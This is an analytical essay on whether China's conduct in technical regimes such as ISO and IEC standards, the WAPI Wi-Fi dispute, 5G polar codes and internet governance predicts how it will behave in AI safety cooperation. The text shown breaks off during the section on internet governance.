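# What China's conduct in technical regimes predicts about AI safety cooperation

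## Status-quo or revisionist: the question and how to test it

A technical regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which states handle one technical problem. An old example is radio, where transmitters interfere across borders, so governments divide up the spectrum at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and engineers work out the details. Other regimes deal with ozone-depleting gases, greenhouse gas emissions, disease outbreaks and nuclear tests. A regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is beginning to form. In July 2026 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed, was established in Shanghai, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a communication line for AI incidents.

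These arrangements are too young to show how China behaves inside an AI regime. The older regimes have records that go back decades, and they have put the Chinese government in situations that are likely to recur in AI safety. Companies stand to gain or lose money from the wording of a rule. Provinces or firms ignore what their government has promised. Outsiders can't tell whether a promise is being kept unless someone gives them access, and a dispute over Taiwan can stop experts from meeting at all. How a government handled such situations before is some evidence of how it will handle them again, but the evidence is limited because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) matters far more to military and economic power than refrigerant gases did.

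### Two labels and their defects

Scholars usually ask the broader question of whether China will join the Western-led order and reform it from inside or build its own, a debate Lim and Ikenberry describe in *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*. In this debate, a status-quo power is a state broadly content with existing international rules and its place in them. A revisionist power tries to change the rules, the bodies that make them, or the distribution of power behind them.

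The labels "status quo" and "revisionist" come from theories of great-power war, which *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?* (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019) summarises. In these theories, the strongest state sets the rules, and then uneven growth shifts power towards others. If the rising states are content, the order endures. If they aren't, the leading state has to accommodate them or face a growing challenge, which often ends in a general war. The labels also matter for everyday policy, because concessions may calm a contented rival but encourage a discontented one. Robert Jervis, a theorist of how states misread each other, thought that the choice between accommodating and coercing a competitor depends on which kind of state it is, according to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations.

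The labels are much harder to apply than to define, because a state can be discontented with different things. Cooley and colleagues separate attitudes to the international order from attitudes to the distribution of military power, which gives four types. A status-quo state accepts both. A reformist state accepts the distribution of power but wants different rules, while a positionalist state accepts the rules but wants a bigger share of the power. A revolutionary state wants to overturn both. China could plausibly be positionalist in the western Pacific and reformist in internet governance at the same time, which a single label would hide.

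People who use these labels also tend to assume that the leading state defends the order, without first examining its conduct. Chan, Hu and He (2019), in *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, compared China and the United States over time on policy pronouncements, participation in institutions and agreements, and votes at the United Nations. Their results went against the usual assumption that rising powers try to change the order and incumbents try to preserve it. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, note that the first Trump administration blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization and withdrew from agreements on climate, arms control, health and trade. They call this a "frontal assault" on an order that the United States had led. Researchers at the Carnegie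 Endowment (2026) date the major powers' disregard for global institutions to before the last decade. Because the status quo is itself changing, China could look more revisionist one year and less the next without changing its own conduct, depending on events in Washington.

Intentions are also a problem, because leaders can conceal them and change them. A seminar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, discussed this problem and analysts' habit of accusing states of wanting to overthrow an "international order" that the analysts don't define. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro warns that pairing a bad revisionist China with a good status-quo America produces assumptions that get in the way of sound policy, an argument summarised in *Problems with Revisionism* by APARC, Stanford's research centre on Asia.

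### Johnston's indicators, and his several orders

In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston proposed five indicators for judging whether a state is status-quo or revisionist. The first three concern rules: whether the state takes part in the institutions that regulate its community, whether it obeys their rules once inside, and whether it uses its position to rewrite those rules in ways that defeat the institution's purpose. The other two concern power: whether its leaders clearly prefer a radical redistribution of material power, and whether they act on that preference with military force as a main tool. Cooley and colleagues later drew a similar division between rules and power. Johnston concluded that Chinese behaviour leaned towards the status quo in several respects, although a growing number of commentators saw China as a source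 of instability.

Fifteen years later, the record was more mixed. Mazarr, Heath and Cevallos (2018), in *China and the International Order*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, found that since the 1980s China had matched most other countries in the level and quality of its participation in that order, except on human rights and liberal values. The Chinese government supported the main norms on trade and the spread of weapons but fell well short of full compliance. Its industrial policy seemed to them a deliberate way around the spirit of the rules. They also noted that China, like the United States and other major powers, demands exceptions when it sees vital interests at stake.

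Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, argues that asking whether China is a status-quo or revisionist power is the wrong question, because there is no single, American-dominated order for it to support or oppose. There are several orders in different domains, and China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. Natalizia and Termine (2020), in *Tracing the modes of China's revisionism in the Indo-Pacific*, list the eight he distinguishes: constitutive (the basic rules of statehood and sovereignty), military, political development, social development, trade, financial, environmental and information. AI is not one of the eight. It could fall under trade, information or military affairs depending on whether the issue is chips, chatbots or weapons, and Johnston's argument gives a reason to expect different Chinese conduct in each.

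### The case that China is revisionist

American governments have mostly been less careful about such distinctions. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 listed "the revisionist powers of China and Russia" among the main challengers to the United States. *The US and China*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, pointed out that the document uses the word "revisionist" only once, and called the United States a status-quo power "led by a revisionist president". The Pentagon wrote in 2018 that China was seeking "Indo-Pacific regional hegemony in the near-term". The Biden administration took the same view in 2022, describing China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the means. In its strategy of late 2025, the second Trump administration wrote more about rebalancing trade and deterring a war over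 Taiwan than about a contest over world order.

Strategy documents reflect what governments believe or what they want their legislatures to fund. The fullest scholarly argument that China is revisionist is Rush Doshi's book *The Long Game* (2021). Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, compared Communist Party texts and speeches with Chinese conduct. He concluded that the leadership has followed a strategy of displacing American order, first in Asia and then globally. In his account, the strategy began after 1989, when the Tiananmen crackdown, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look like the main threat. Chinese leaders responded by quietly trying to blunt American power. After the 2008 financial crisis, he argues, they turned to building a regional order, and from about 2016 they extended their ambitions globally.

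Johnston counted China's joining of regional bodies in its favour, but Doshi argues that China joined those in Asia in the 1990s partly to keep them weak and to limit what Washington could do through them. If he is right, membership shows little about whether a state is content with the existing order. Telling the two accounts apart requires knowing whether China, after joining, obeyed rules that went against its interests, and whether the bodies could still do their job. It is also unclear whether Chinese strategists have a finished design for the world. Leonard (2026) reports in *Pax Sinica* that Chinese thinkers tend not to work out the details of a China-led order and are planning for disorder instead. This fits a strategy of weakening American influence wherever the chance arises better than it fits a blueprint.

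Natalizia and Termine propose a position between the two. They borrow a distinction from Robert Gilpin, a theorist of great-power war, between revolutionary revisionism, which seeks to overthrow an order, and incremental revisionism, which seeks changes within it. To see which fits China, they compare its regional security policy from 1989 to 2019 with Japan's from 1926 to 1941. Japan started five wars and 33 lesser military disputes, left the League of Nations, and made 13 new territorial claims. China started 52 such disputes but no wars, and it pressed existing claims harder without adding new ones. Their separate article, *China may be challenging the US-led international order*, describes an incremental revisionist as still partly valuing the order it is changing.

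The comparison is suggestive, but it is easy to seem moderate beside imperial Japan. Some of the military evidence is also weaker than it looks. Natalizia and Termine point out that China spent on average 1.9 per cent of its national income on defence while the United States spent 3.6 per cent, but a steady share of an economy that grew as fast as China's still pays for a very large build-up. The bigger problem for forecasting is that "incremental revisionist" fits almost any behaviour short of war, including both joining a body and objecting to its rules. A useful theory has to predict when China will do each.

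### Two theories that yield predictions

Weiss and Wallace look for the answer in China's domestic politics, using two variables. Centrality is how closely an authoritarian government believes an issue is tied to its survival. Since Mao's death the Party has justified its rule by nationalism, economic growth and public safety, and an issue becomes central when people can readily link it to one of these. Heterogeneity is how much ministries, provinces, companies or the public disagree about what the government should do.

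Centrality determines how hard the leadership fights. On a central issue, it commits more resources, resists foreign pressure, and will act alone or form a coalition with like-minded states if others won't give way. On a peripheral issue, it compromises or lets others do the work. Heterogeneity determines how fully China keeps its promises. When strong interests at home disagree, negotiations drag on, the leadership has to compensate the losers, and local officials and firms only partly carry out the agreement. Foreign governments then struggle to tell bad faith from weak control, so such agreements need more monitoring.

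Taiwan is the clearest case of a central issue on which Chinese elites and the public largely agree, and the government makes no concessions on it. UN peacekeeping is peripheral and uncontroversial, and China went from opposing it in the 1970s to actively contributing in the 2000s. Missile exports are peripheral for the regime but valuable to particular Chinese suppliers. China helped redesign an Iranian reactor under the 2015 nuclear deal but failed to stop ballistic missile technology from reaching Iran.

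Weiss and Wallace did not write about AI, but their variables carry over without much strain. AI bears on growth, on national rivalry with the United States and, through chatbots and recommendation systems, on control of public opinion, which the leadership treats as a matter of the Party's survival. It is therefore about as central as an issue can be. Chinese AI companies, local governments that compete for investment, regulators and the military presumably want different things from AI rules. The theory then implies the following:

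- The leadership will make no concessions on its control of AI content inside China, and will try to write sovereignty into any international text.
- It may negotiate over limits on frontier AI, but slowly, and Chinese firms and provinces will comply unevenly unless someone checks.
- It will be most flexible on narrow technical matters that threaten none of the Party's claims to rule, such as shared terms for describing an accident.

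Pressure from abroad is likely to backfire if Chinese officials can present safety limits as an attempt to hold the country back. Weiss and Wallace cite survey work on the trade war, in which Chinese respondents backed the government's handling of it much more when the question described a geopolitical struggle than when it mentioned economic costs. An AI accident that hurt many people in China would make safety limits easier to accept, because it would make AI a public safety issue.

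In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) study bargaining between states and, by their own account, leave out Chinese domestic politics. In their model, a state has good outside options if it can do well without the regime, and it is indispensable if the regime can't work without it. A rising power with poor outside options invests in the regime because it needs the regime to succeed. One with good outside options free-rides on the established powers if it is not indispensable. If it is indispensable, it "holds up" the regime by threatening to withhold support until it wins concessions. The three use this model to explain shifts in China's policy on North Korea's nuclear programme and on the regulation of international finance.

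Their theory suggests that hold-up would be the normal case in AI safety. China is indispensable to a treaty limiting frontier AI, which would achieve little without the strongest developers outside the United States. China also seems to have good outside options, since it can regulate AI at home and use WAICO as a forum abroad. One would therefore expect Chinese negotiators to ask for something in return for joining, most obviously relief from American export controls on advanced chips. In areas where China is not needed, such as basic research on how to test models, it would use what others publish. It would invest where it has no good alternative, as with a warning line between two nuclear-armed states, which neither can run alone.

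The theories often predict the same thing, so the useful tests are cases where they disagree. Suppose Washington offered to loosen its chip controls in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres. Kastner and colleagues' theory suggests that a good enough offer could succeed, while Weiss and Wallace's suggests that any offer would probably fail if the inspections touched systems the Party considers essential to its security. The theories also differ on what would follow a serious AI accident inside China. Under Weiss and Wallace's theory, the accident alone might change Chinese policy, but under Kastner and colleagues' theory it would do so only if it convinced the leadership that China couldn't manage the danger by itself.

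It is hard to say in advance what either theory predicts. Weiss and Wallace concede that an issue's centrality changes, because interest groups and the government itself work to make issues seem more or less vital. They also argue that a state's outside options often reflect domestic calculations, which would make Kastner and colleagues' variables depend partly on Weiss and Wallace's. Analysts with enough freedom to reclassify an issue afterwards can make either theory fit any outcome.

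### The five questions

A plainer test is to ask the same five questions about every regime and compare the answers. These questions cover most of what matters for AI safety. The first three are based on Johnston's indicators on rules. The other two concern verification (checks by other parties that a state is doing what it promised) and linkage (suspending cooperation on one matter because of a dispute over another).

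1. Did China join? The answer is yes if it became a full member and took part in the work, partly if it joined late, with major reservations or only some of the agreements, and no if it stayed out.
2. Did it try to change the rules? The answer is yes if Chinese officials or companies sought to alter the core rules or who makes them, or backed a rival body, partly if they sought smaller changes through the ordinary procedures, and no if they took the rules as they found them.
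3. Did it keep its promises? The answer is yes if independent evidence shows at most minor lapses, partly if China met some commitments and missed others or corrected a serious breach, and no if it persistently broke a central commitment.
4. Did it accept outside checking? The answer is yes if foreign or international bodies can inspect or measure without case-by-case permission, partly if China reports its own data for others to review or admits inspectors on terms it controls, and no if outsiders have only the government's word.
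5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? The answer is yes if the work continued through a serious dispute, partly if it stopped and later resumed, and no if it collapsed.

A "yes" to one of these questions is not always a good sign. Every active member of a standards body, where companies or states agree on technical specifications, tries to change the body's rules, and American firms do so all the time. Keeping a promise also counts for little if China would have done the same thing anyway, so the answer to the question about promises should note how much China had to give up. The same scoring has to apply to the United States, which has stayed out of some of these regimes, left others, and broken off talks on its own initiative.

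Some of these answers distinguish between the rival views better than others. Doshi's argument shows that membership can't tell us whether China is contented or a patient challenger. It would be harder to explain why a China trying to weaken regimes from within would keep burdensome promises under outside inspection, or why a contented China would join regimes and then refuse inspection and stall their work. If the answers vary sharply from one regime to the next, that would support Johnston's 2019 view, and the next question is whether centrality or bargaining power better explains the variation.

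## Technical standards: from a Chinese Wi-Fi standard to 5G

China joined the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1957 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1978, according to *China's Evolution in International Standardization* (Gong and Zhang, 2025), a background paper for the World Bank. Its record on technical standards is therefore longer than its record on most other matters. Companies play a larger part in that record than diplomats do.

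A technical standard is a detailed specification that lets products from different makers work together, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the way a laptop encrypts what it sends to a router. Most international standards are voluntary, but if a company ignores one, nobody may be able to connect to its product. Cooperation is easier on standards than in most regimes because a firm that departs from them usually hurts itself.

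### From proposal to patent

Each country has one seat at ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, holds the US seat, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, holds China's. A member proposes a new standard, and if enough others support it and offer experts, a technical committee hands the drafting to a working group. The experts circulate drafts and argue over comments until few objections remain, and then the national bodies vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. The process can take three years or longer, according to *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023).

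Companies develop the specifications for mobile networks in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). A firm joins through one of seven regional standards bodies, and a multinational can join through several. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, has been a member through both the Chinese and the European body. Firms bring written contributions to working groups, whose members revise them until they agree. Formal votes are rare, according to *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF. The ITU, a UN agency, sets performance targets for each generation of networks and approves the finished specifications, though its approval is by then close to a formality.

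Leadership posts matter because the country that holds a committee's secretariat manages the committee's work and helps set its agenda, while the convenor of a working group steers the drafting. People who write the first draft often have an outsized influence on the final one. Patents matter because a company whose invention becomes part of a standard holds a "standard-essential" patent and can charge everyone who builds to that standard. ITIF cites estimates from 2017 that Qualcomm, the American chip designer, could collect up to $16.25 per handset and Ericsson of Sweden $5. Huawei planned in 2021 to charge $2.50.

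### WAPI: a standard by decree

In 2001, Wi-Fi encryption relied on a short key that everyone on a network shared, and attackers could break it easily. China's Ministry of Information Industry brought together state research institutes and companies, including Huawei and the computer makers Lenovo and Founder, to write a replacement called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Gao (2008), who reconstructed the dispute over WAPI from documents and interviews with Chinese experts, considered it more secure than the encryption then in use.

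The conflict arose from how the government introduced WAPI. SAC published it as a national standard in May 2003, and in November regulators announced a ban, effective 1 December, on producing, importing or selling wireless equipment without it. They treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and licensed it to eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have to make their products under an agreement with one of the eleven, often a direct competitor. European governments had earlier required the home-grown GSM mobile standard, partly to favour their own producers, but the secret algorithm and compulsory partnerships went well beyond that precedent.

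Regulators granted foreign firms a delay until June 2004, and the firms used it to organise. Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. In March the American secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation by an industry lobbyist, quotes from the letter. The three officials complained that no other government forced one particular kind of encryption on ordinary consumers. They added that forcing foreign suppliers to hand over technology appeared to break China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

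The two governments settled the matter on 21 April 2004. USTR, the American trade office, listed three Chinese promises: to suspend the mandate indefinitely, to revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and to take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption. Gao reports that in return the United States promised to ease some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for market economy status at the WTO.

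The Chinese government gave up less than it seems, because enforcing the ban in June would have removed the only usable wireless equipment from the Chinese market. Only Founder had obtained certification for WAPI products, and ministry officials conceded that its access points were incompatible with existing Wi-Fi and too expensive to make. This fits the bargaining theory of Kastner and colleagues, in which a state's leverage depends on how well it can do without the others. The size of the Chinese market encouraged the ministry to attempt the ban, but it stopped because China had no working alternative to existing Wi-Fi.

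China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, as it had promised. The rival proposal, 802.11i, came from the IEEE, the US-based engineers' association that maintains the Wi-Fi standards. The IEEE had earlier offered to work WAPI into its own design. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend the committee's November 2004 meeting in Florida. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. After further talks failed, both proposals went to a fast-track ballot, which skips the drafting stages. In March 2006, eight of the 30 countries that voted on WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported 802.11i.

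According to InformationWeek, some national bodies explained their votes by objecting that the Chinese had developed WAPI behind closed doors, that it didn't work with existing equipment, and that the algorithm was still secret. Without seeing the algorithm, nobody could rule out a hidden way to read the traffic. Some members also complained about the intense lobbying. SAC appealed twice, accusing the IEEE of a conspiracy, and its delegation walked out of another meeting in June. SAC had fair grounds to complain about the visas, but three more experts in Florida would hardly have reversed a vote of that size.

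It is less clear whether China kept its 2004 promise. In December 2005 three ministries told government buyers to give priority to domestic wireless technology. Chinese officials defended this by saying that China had made no WTO commitments on government purchasing. A more serious complaint appeared in the WTO paper *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), in which American officials wrote that the Chinese ministry would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and that ministry officials admitted there was no written rule. If that account is right, the government formally kept the suspension but unofficially brought back part of the mandate, in a milder form that let foreign phones use Wi-Fi as well.

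### Polar codes: a standard by committee

By 2016 Chinese companies had something to offer that foreigners wanted. Radio signals pick up errors, so transmitters add redundant bits that let the receiver repair the message. The method for adding these bits is called a channel code, and 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arikan invented in 2009. Engineers at the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering describe polar codes as the first family that reaches the theoretical limit of reliable transmission on a wide range of channels and can be encoded and decoded efficiently. Qualcomm and many others preferred low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, an older and better-tested technique.

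On 8 October 2016 Huawei (2016) announced that a field trial had shown polar codes could serve all three main uses of 5G: fast broadband, highly reliable links for machines, and large numbers of simple connected devices. Two days later 3GPP's working group on the radio signal met in Lisbon. In a few slides, 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others warned that polar codes carried "significant risk" because they had no commercial implementation yet.

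3GPP chose LDPC for the data channel, which carries the user's traffic. In that round, according to TechNode (2018), a website that covers Chinese technology, only Huawei voted to use polar codes alone, Lenovo voted for LDPC, and most Chinese manufacturers wanted a combination of the two. In November, 3GPP chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short instructions that tell a phone when and how to transmit, and this time Lenovo voted for Huawei's proposal. 3GPP also adopted polar codes for the channel that broadcasts basic information about the network. Huawei got an important part of the standard but much less than it had asked for.

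A Lenovo vice-president quoted in China Policy's *global 5G standards* said that a proposal needed more than 71 per cent of votes. Chinese firms could not reach that threshold alone. ITIF counted 710 member companies and organisations in 3GPP in 2021, 128 of which had joined through the Chinese body.

In May 2018, Chinese internet users discovered that Lenovo had voted against Huawei and accused the company of disloyalty. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, came out of retirement to defend it. In a letter quoted in Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash*, he wrote that "Chinese companies should be united and not torn apart by outsiders". ITIF treats the episode as possible evidence that Chinese firms coordinate their votes. That seems too strong for 2016, because Lenovo's two votes concerned different channels and the letter came eighteen months later. But Chinese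 executives now know that voting against Huawei can provoke a public backlash, even if no official intervenes.

A rough patent search for ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* found that Huawei held about 23 per cent of the granted patents on polar codes, the largest share, while Qualcomm had the most applications pending. Polar codes succeeded where WAPI failed largely because anyone could read, test and improve them, and because foreign companies could expect to earn money from them.

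### The growth in numbers

Between those two episodes, Chinese participation in standards bodies grew greatly. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) has the most careful count, based on two decades of annual reports and archived web pages. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, has more recent figures for ISO.

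| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts (secretariats and convenors) | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 | OECD countries held 84% of all such posts in 2023 | United States Studies Centre |
| ISO committees with Chinese participation | 465 in 2005 | 778 in March 2025 | Germany 721, United States 562 | United States Studies Centre; Clingendael |
| ISO secretariats alone | 51 in 2012 | 90 in March 2025 | Germany 134, United States 92 | Gong and Zhang; Clingendael |
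| IEC secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | Germany 38, United States 27 | United States Studies Centre |
| Chinese companies' share of contributions to ITU telecom standards | 4% in 2002 | 55% in 2021 | | United States Studies Centre |

China sits on 195 of the IEC's 216 committees. In ISO, OECD countries hold 84 per cent of the leadership posts and all other countries except China hold 4.5 per cent, which leaves China with between 11 and 12 per cent. The centre's researchers compared these shares with national output of patents and scientific articles and concluded that China still has fewer posts than its research would suggest, while European countries have more.

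China has also adopted more international standards at home. Gong and Zhang put its rate of converting international standards into national ones at 38 per cent by 2001 and 82 per cent in 2023. The government's 2021 standardisation strategy set a target of 85 per cent alignment between domestic and international standards, which Sheehan and Feldgoise thought out of reach for the foreseeable future. Their view is hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent figure unless the two percentages measure different things. The target is also ambiguous, because China can align the two sets of standards by adopting foreign ones or by getting its own accepted abroad.

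Counts of posts and proposals are weak evidence of China's influence over standards. A committee seat may mean one delegate or ten. ISO does not publish the national origin of its standards' authors, so outsiders cannot work out how often Chinese drafts pass. The counts also rise with volume regardless of quality, and Chinese governments pay companies for proposals to international bodies. SAC's reporting forms record the number of posts held, votes cast and standards converted. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered from a defence contractor's research arm, reports complaints from standards experts that Chinese delegates submit many low-quality proposals, some of them not even technical.

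3GPP publishes enough data to assess the quality of contributions, at least roughly. By ITIF's figures, Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G by 2019 and Ericsson 15,072. Members approved 30 per cent of Huawei's and 34 per cent of Ericsson's, or about 5,800 and 5,100 respectively. Huawei had a slightly lower approval rate but more approvals overall, which is about what one would expect from the largest equipment maker. Patent shares are a weaker measure. According to Gong and Zhang, Chinese firms held 40.8 per cent of the 5G patent families declared essential by December 2024, but companies make these declarations themselves, and analysts who try to exclude the inessential patents disagree about who leads.

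### Alarm and scepticism

Analysts alarmed by China's work on standards point first to the role of the state. Clingendael's researchers say that SAC sets the strategy, institutes attached to ministries develop the specifications, and central and regional governments reward the firms that lead the work. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, many of them partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. The researchers argue that adopting Chinese specifications makes countries more likely to support them in international bodies. European practitioners have also reported that Chinese delegates persuade others to vote with them, although the rules forbid countries to align their votes. Exovera's analysts worry more about early documents such as terminologies, roadmaps and reference architectures, which attract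 little attention but shape the standards that follow.

Sheehan and Feldgoise think much of this misunderstands how standards bodies work. A faction that wants to force through a bad standard has to get it past a committee of experts and then persuade companies to adopt it voluntarily. They reviewed fifteen submissions from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a US government inquiry in 2021. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned the concern. American standards professionals told them privately that such cases were exceptions. Bloc voting does happen. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants at two telecom meetings had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. But Chinese experts cited by Sheehan and Feldgoise say the Belt and Road agreements on standards have "no substance".

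Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge an obvious weakness in this evidence. Companies with business in China have reasons to keep quiet, and some may also have feared that complaints would provoke a clumsy response from Washington. Still, the two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Exovera's analysts also report that most industry experts consider ISO and IEC robust, and nearly everyone names the ITU's standardisation arm as the exception. Its core members are governments, its safeguards are weaker, and some American companies have left because it receives so many poor proposals. The two camps disagree mainly over whether ISO and 3GPP will come to resemble the ITU. So far, the best-documented Chinese attempt to push a closed standard through ISO is WAPI, which was heavily defeated.

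Standards passed through the ITU can still do harm without dominating abroad. WTO rules require members to base their technical requirements on international standards where these exist, so that governments can't use domestic ones to keep out foreign products. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that China can pass a domestic standard through the ITU and then require it at home as an "international" one. This would lawfully achieve much of what the WAPI decree attempted.

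State-led and company-led systems are also less distinct than they were in 2003. Chinese reformers have tried to give industry a larger role. China Standards 2035, a research project that SAC launched in 2018, had a title that alarmed many in Washington. It mostly recommended strengthening companies within a state-guided system, and bureaucratic infighting kept officials from fully adopting it. A revised law in force since 2018 recognises standards written by industry associations. Their share of all Chinese standards, excluding those that firms write for themselves, rose from 6 per cent in 2018 to 28 per cent in 2023. Clingendael's researchers see this as a way to improve the state's system rather than loosen its control. Meanwhile, Western governments have moved towards directing standards more. The American strategy of 2023 calls for standards that "reflect our values", and the European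 Union's strategy of 2022 gives officials a larger role.

### Export controls and 6G

American policy has kept some American engineers out of standards meetings. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which stops American companies from sending Huawei controlled goods or technology without a licence. Explaining a technical idea in a meeting that Huawei attends can count as sending technology, so some American companies told their engineers to say little or stay away, while Huawei's engineers continued to take part. The department issued an exception for standards work in June 2020. Two years later Exovera's analysts were still asking the government to clarify rules that could "accidentally discourage" American participation, and at the end of 2024 the United States Studies Centre recommended clearer instructions for experts on what they may discuss. It is hard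 to say how many engineers stayed away, but the controls had the opposite effect from what American officials wanted in standards bodies.

The next test is 6G. China set up a national 6G working group in June 2019, the month after Huawei's listing, and Gong and Zhang count Apple and Samsung among its participants. According to Clingendael, the ITU approved three Chinese 6G proposals in September 2024 as candidate frameworks for further study. All eleven Chinese nominees for chair and vice-chair posts in the ITU's standards arm won election for 2025–2028. Huawei has the second most 6G patent applications in the world, at 3,435.

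These are early positions. The ITU mainly sets requirements, and in 2026 the companies in 3GPP are still studying designs, with the first full specifications due towards the end of the decade. Exovera's analysts warned in 2022 that standards could split into rival Chinese and Western versions, as they had in earlier generations. The ITU and 3GPP accepted China's own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, around 2000, but it spread little beyond China. A single 6G standard with both Chinese and American patents would be strong evidence that the regime can withstand the rivalry between the two governments. Two incompatible standards would show that much of the alarm was justified, though it would matter which side broke away first.

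### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It is a full member of ISO and IEC, its communications standards association joined 3GPP in 2004, and it takes part in more ISO committees than any other country.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. The government tried to replace an international standard by decree in 2003, but it then sought approval through ISO's procedures. In 3GPP, Chinese companies have competed over the content of standards and left the procedures alone. Its ambitions at the ITU go further, above all on the internet.
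3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It suspended the WAPI mandate and took the standard to ISO, at little cost to itself, and then apparently revived a weaker requirement for phones without publishing it.
4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. Anyone can buy a Chinese phone and test whether it meets a 3GPP specification, and companies' contributions there are open to read. Outsiders could not examine WAPI's algorithm, and they can't see what Chinese officials tell companies before a vote.
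5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Yes. Work continued through the visa dispute, two Chinese walkouts, the trade war and Huawei's listing, and the main interruption came from American rules. Companies in both countries wanted equipment that they could sell everywhere, a commercial incentive that limits on frontier AI would mostly lack.

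## Internet governance: who should run the network

No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the domain name system, which translates a website's name into the number that computers use to find it. ICANN also allocates large blocks of those numbers to regional registries. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols, the common rules by which computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, so anyone can join a mailing list and propose or argue for a design. Network operators then decide for themselves whether to use the result. The ITU, where governments vote, deals with radio spectrum, satellite orbits and the rules for international telephone traffic.

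This arrangement is a form of multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share the rule-making. The Chinese government prefers multilateral governance, in which governments make the rules, usually through the United Nations. Chinese officials and companies argued about what the Wi-Fi and 5G standards should contain, but for more than twenty years the Chinese government has argued about who should make the rules for the internet.

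### Cyber sovereignty

China's position rests on "cyber sovereignty", which Chinese officials use to mean that each state has the right to govern the internet on its own territory, including the cables, the data and what people may read and publish, without interference from other states. In a 2010 white paper, the government wrote that inside China the internet "is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty". Xi Jinping extended the idea to international governance in a December 2015 speech, arguing that states should choose their own model of regulation and take part in governing cyberspace as equals.

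Much of China's claim to sovereignty over its internet is uncontroversial. In 2013 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that sovereignty applies to the network equipment inside a country's borders. Every government regulates its telecom companies and bans some content. Disputes arise when Chinese officials treat foreign criticism of censorship as interference, and when they argue that governments, because they are sovereign, should jointly run the internet's technical functions.

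The Chinese government had a real grievance. Until October 2016, ICANN managed the top level of the domain name system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which gave the US government a formal say that no other government had. ICANN's committee of governments can only advise. American companies and engineers have also been prominent in the technical bodies from the start. In the UN, by contrast, each state has one vote, and China can expect sympathy from many developing countries.

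Domestic politics probably matters more than any of this. The internet directly affects the government's control of public opinion, which makes it a central issue in Weiss and Wallace's sense. Multi-stakeholder bodies also let foreign companies and activists speak for themselves. Chinese companies and associations rarely contradict their government in public, so seats for non-government members are mostly a disadvantage for the leadership.

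The fear that Washington could use ICANN to cut off a rival now seems less justified than it did. In early 2022, days after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to disable Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the naming system working for everyone.

### Tunis and Dubai

The first big contest took place at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Chinese diplomats wanted governments to lead and an international body to take over the American role, but the United States refused to give up its contract. The compromise text defined internet governance as the work of governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles", a phrase each side could read its own way. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to everyone but has no power to make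 decisions. Finally, it promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, which twenty years later still had not agreed on what the term meant.

In December 2012 the ITU met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty mostly about how telephone companies exchange traffic. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states circulated a draft giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew it after strong objections. The final text kept only mild provisions: articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution about the ITU's role in the growth of the internet.

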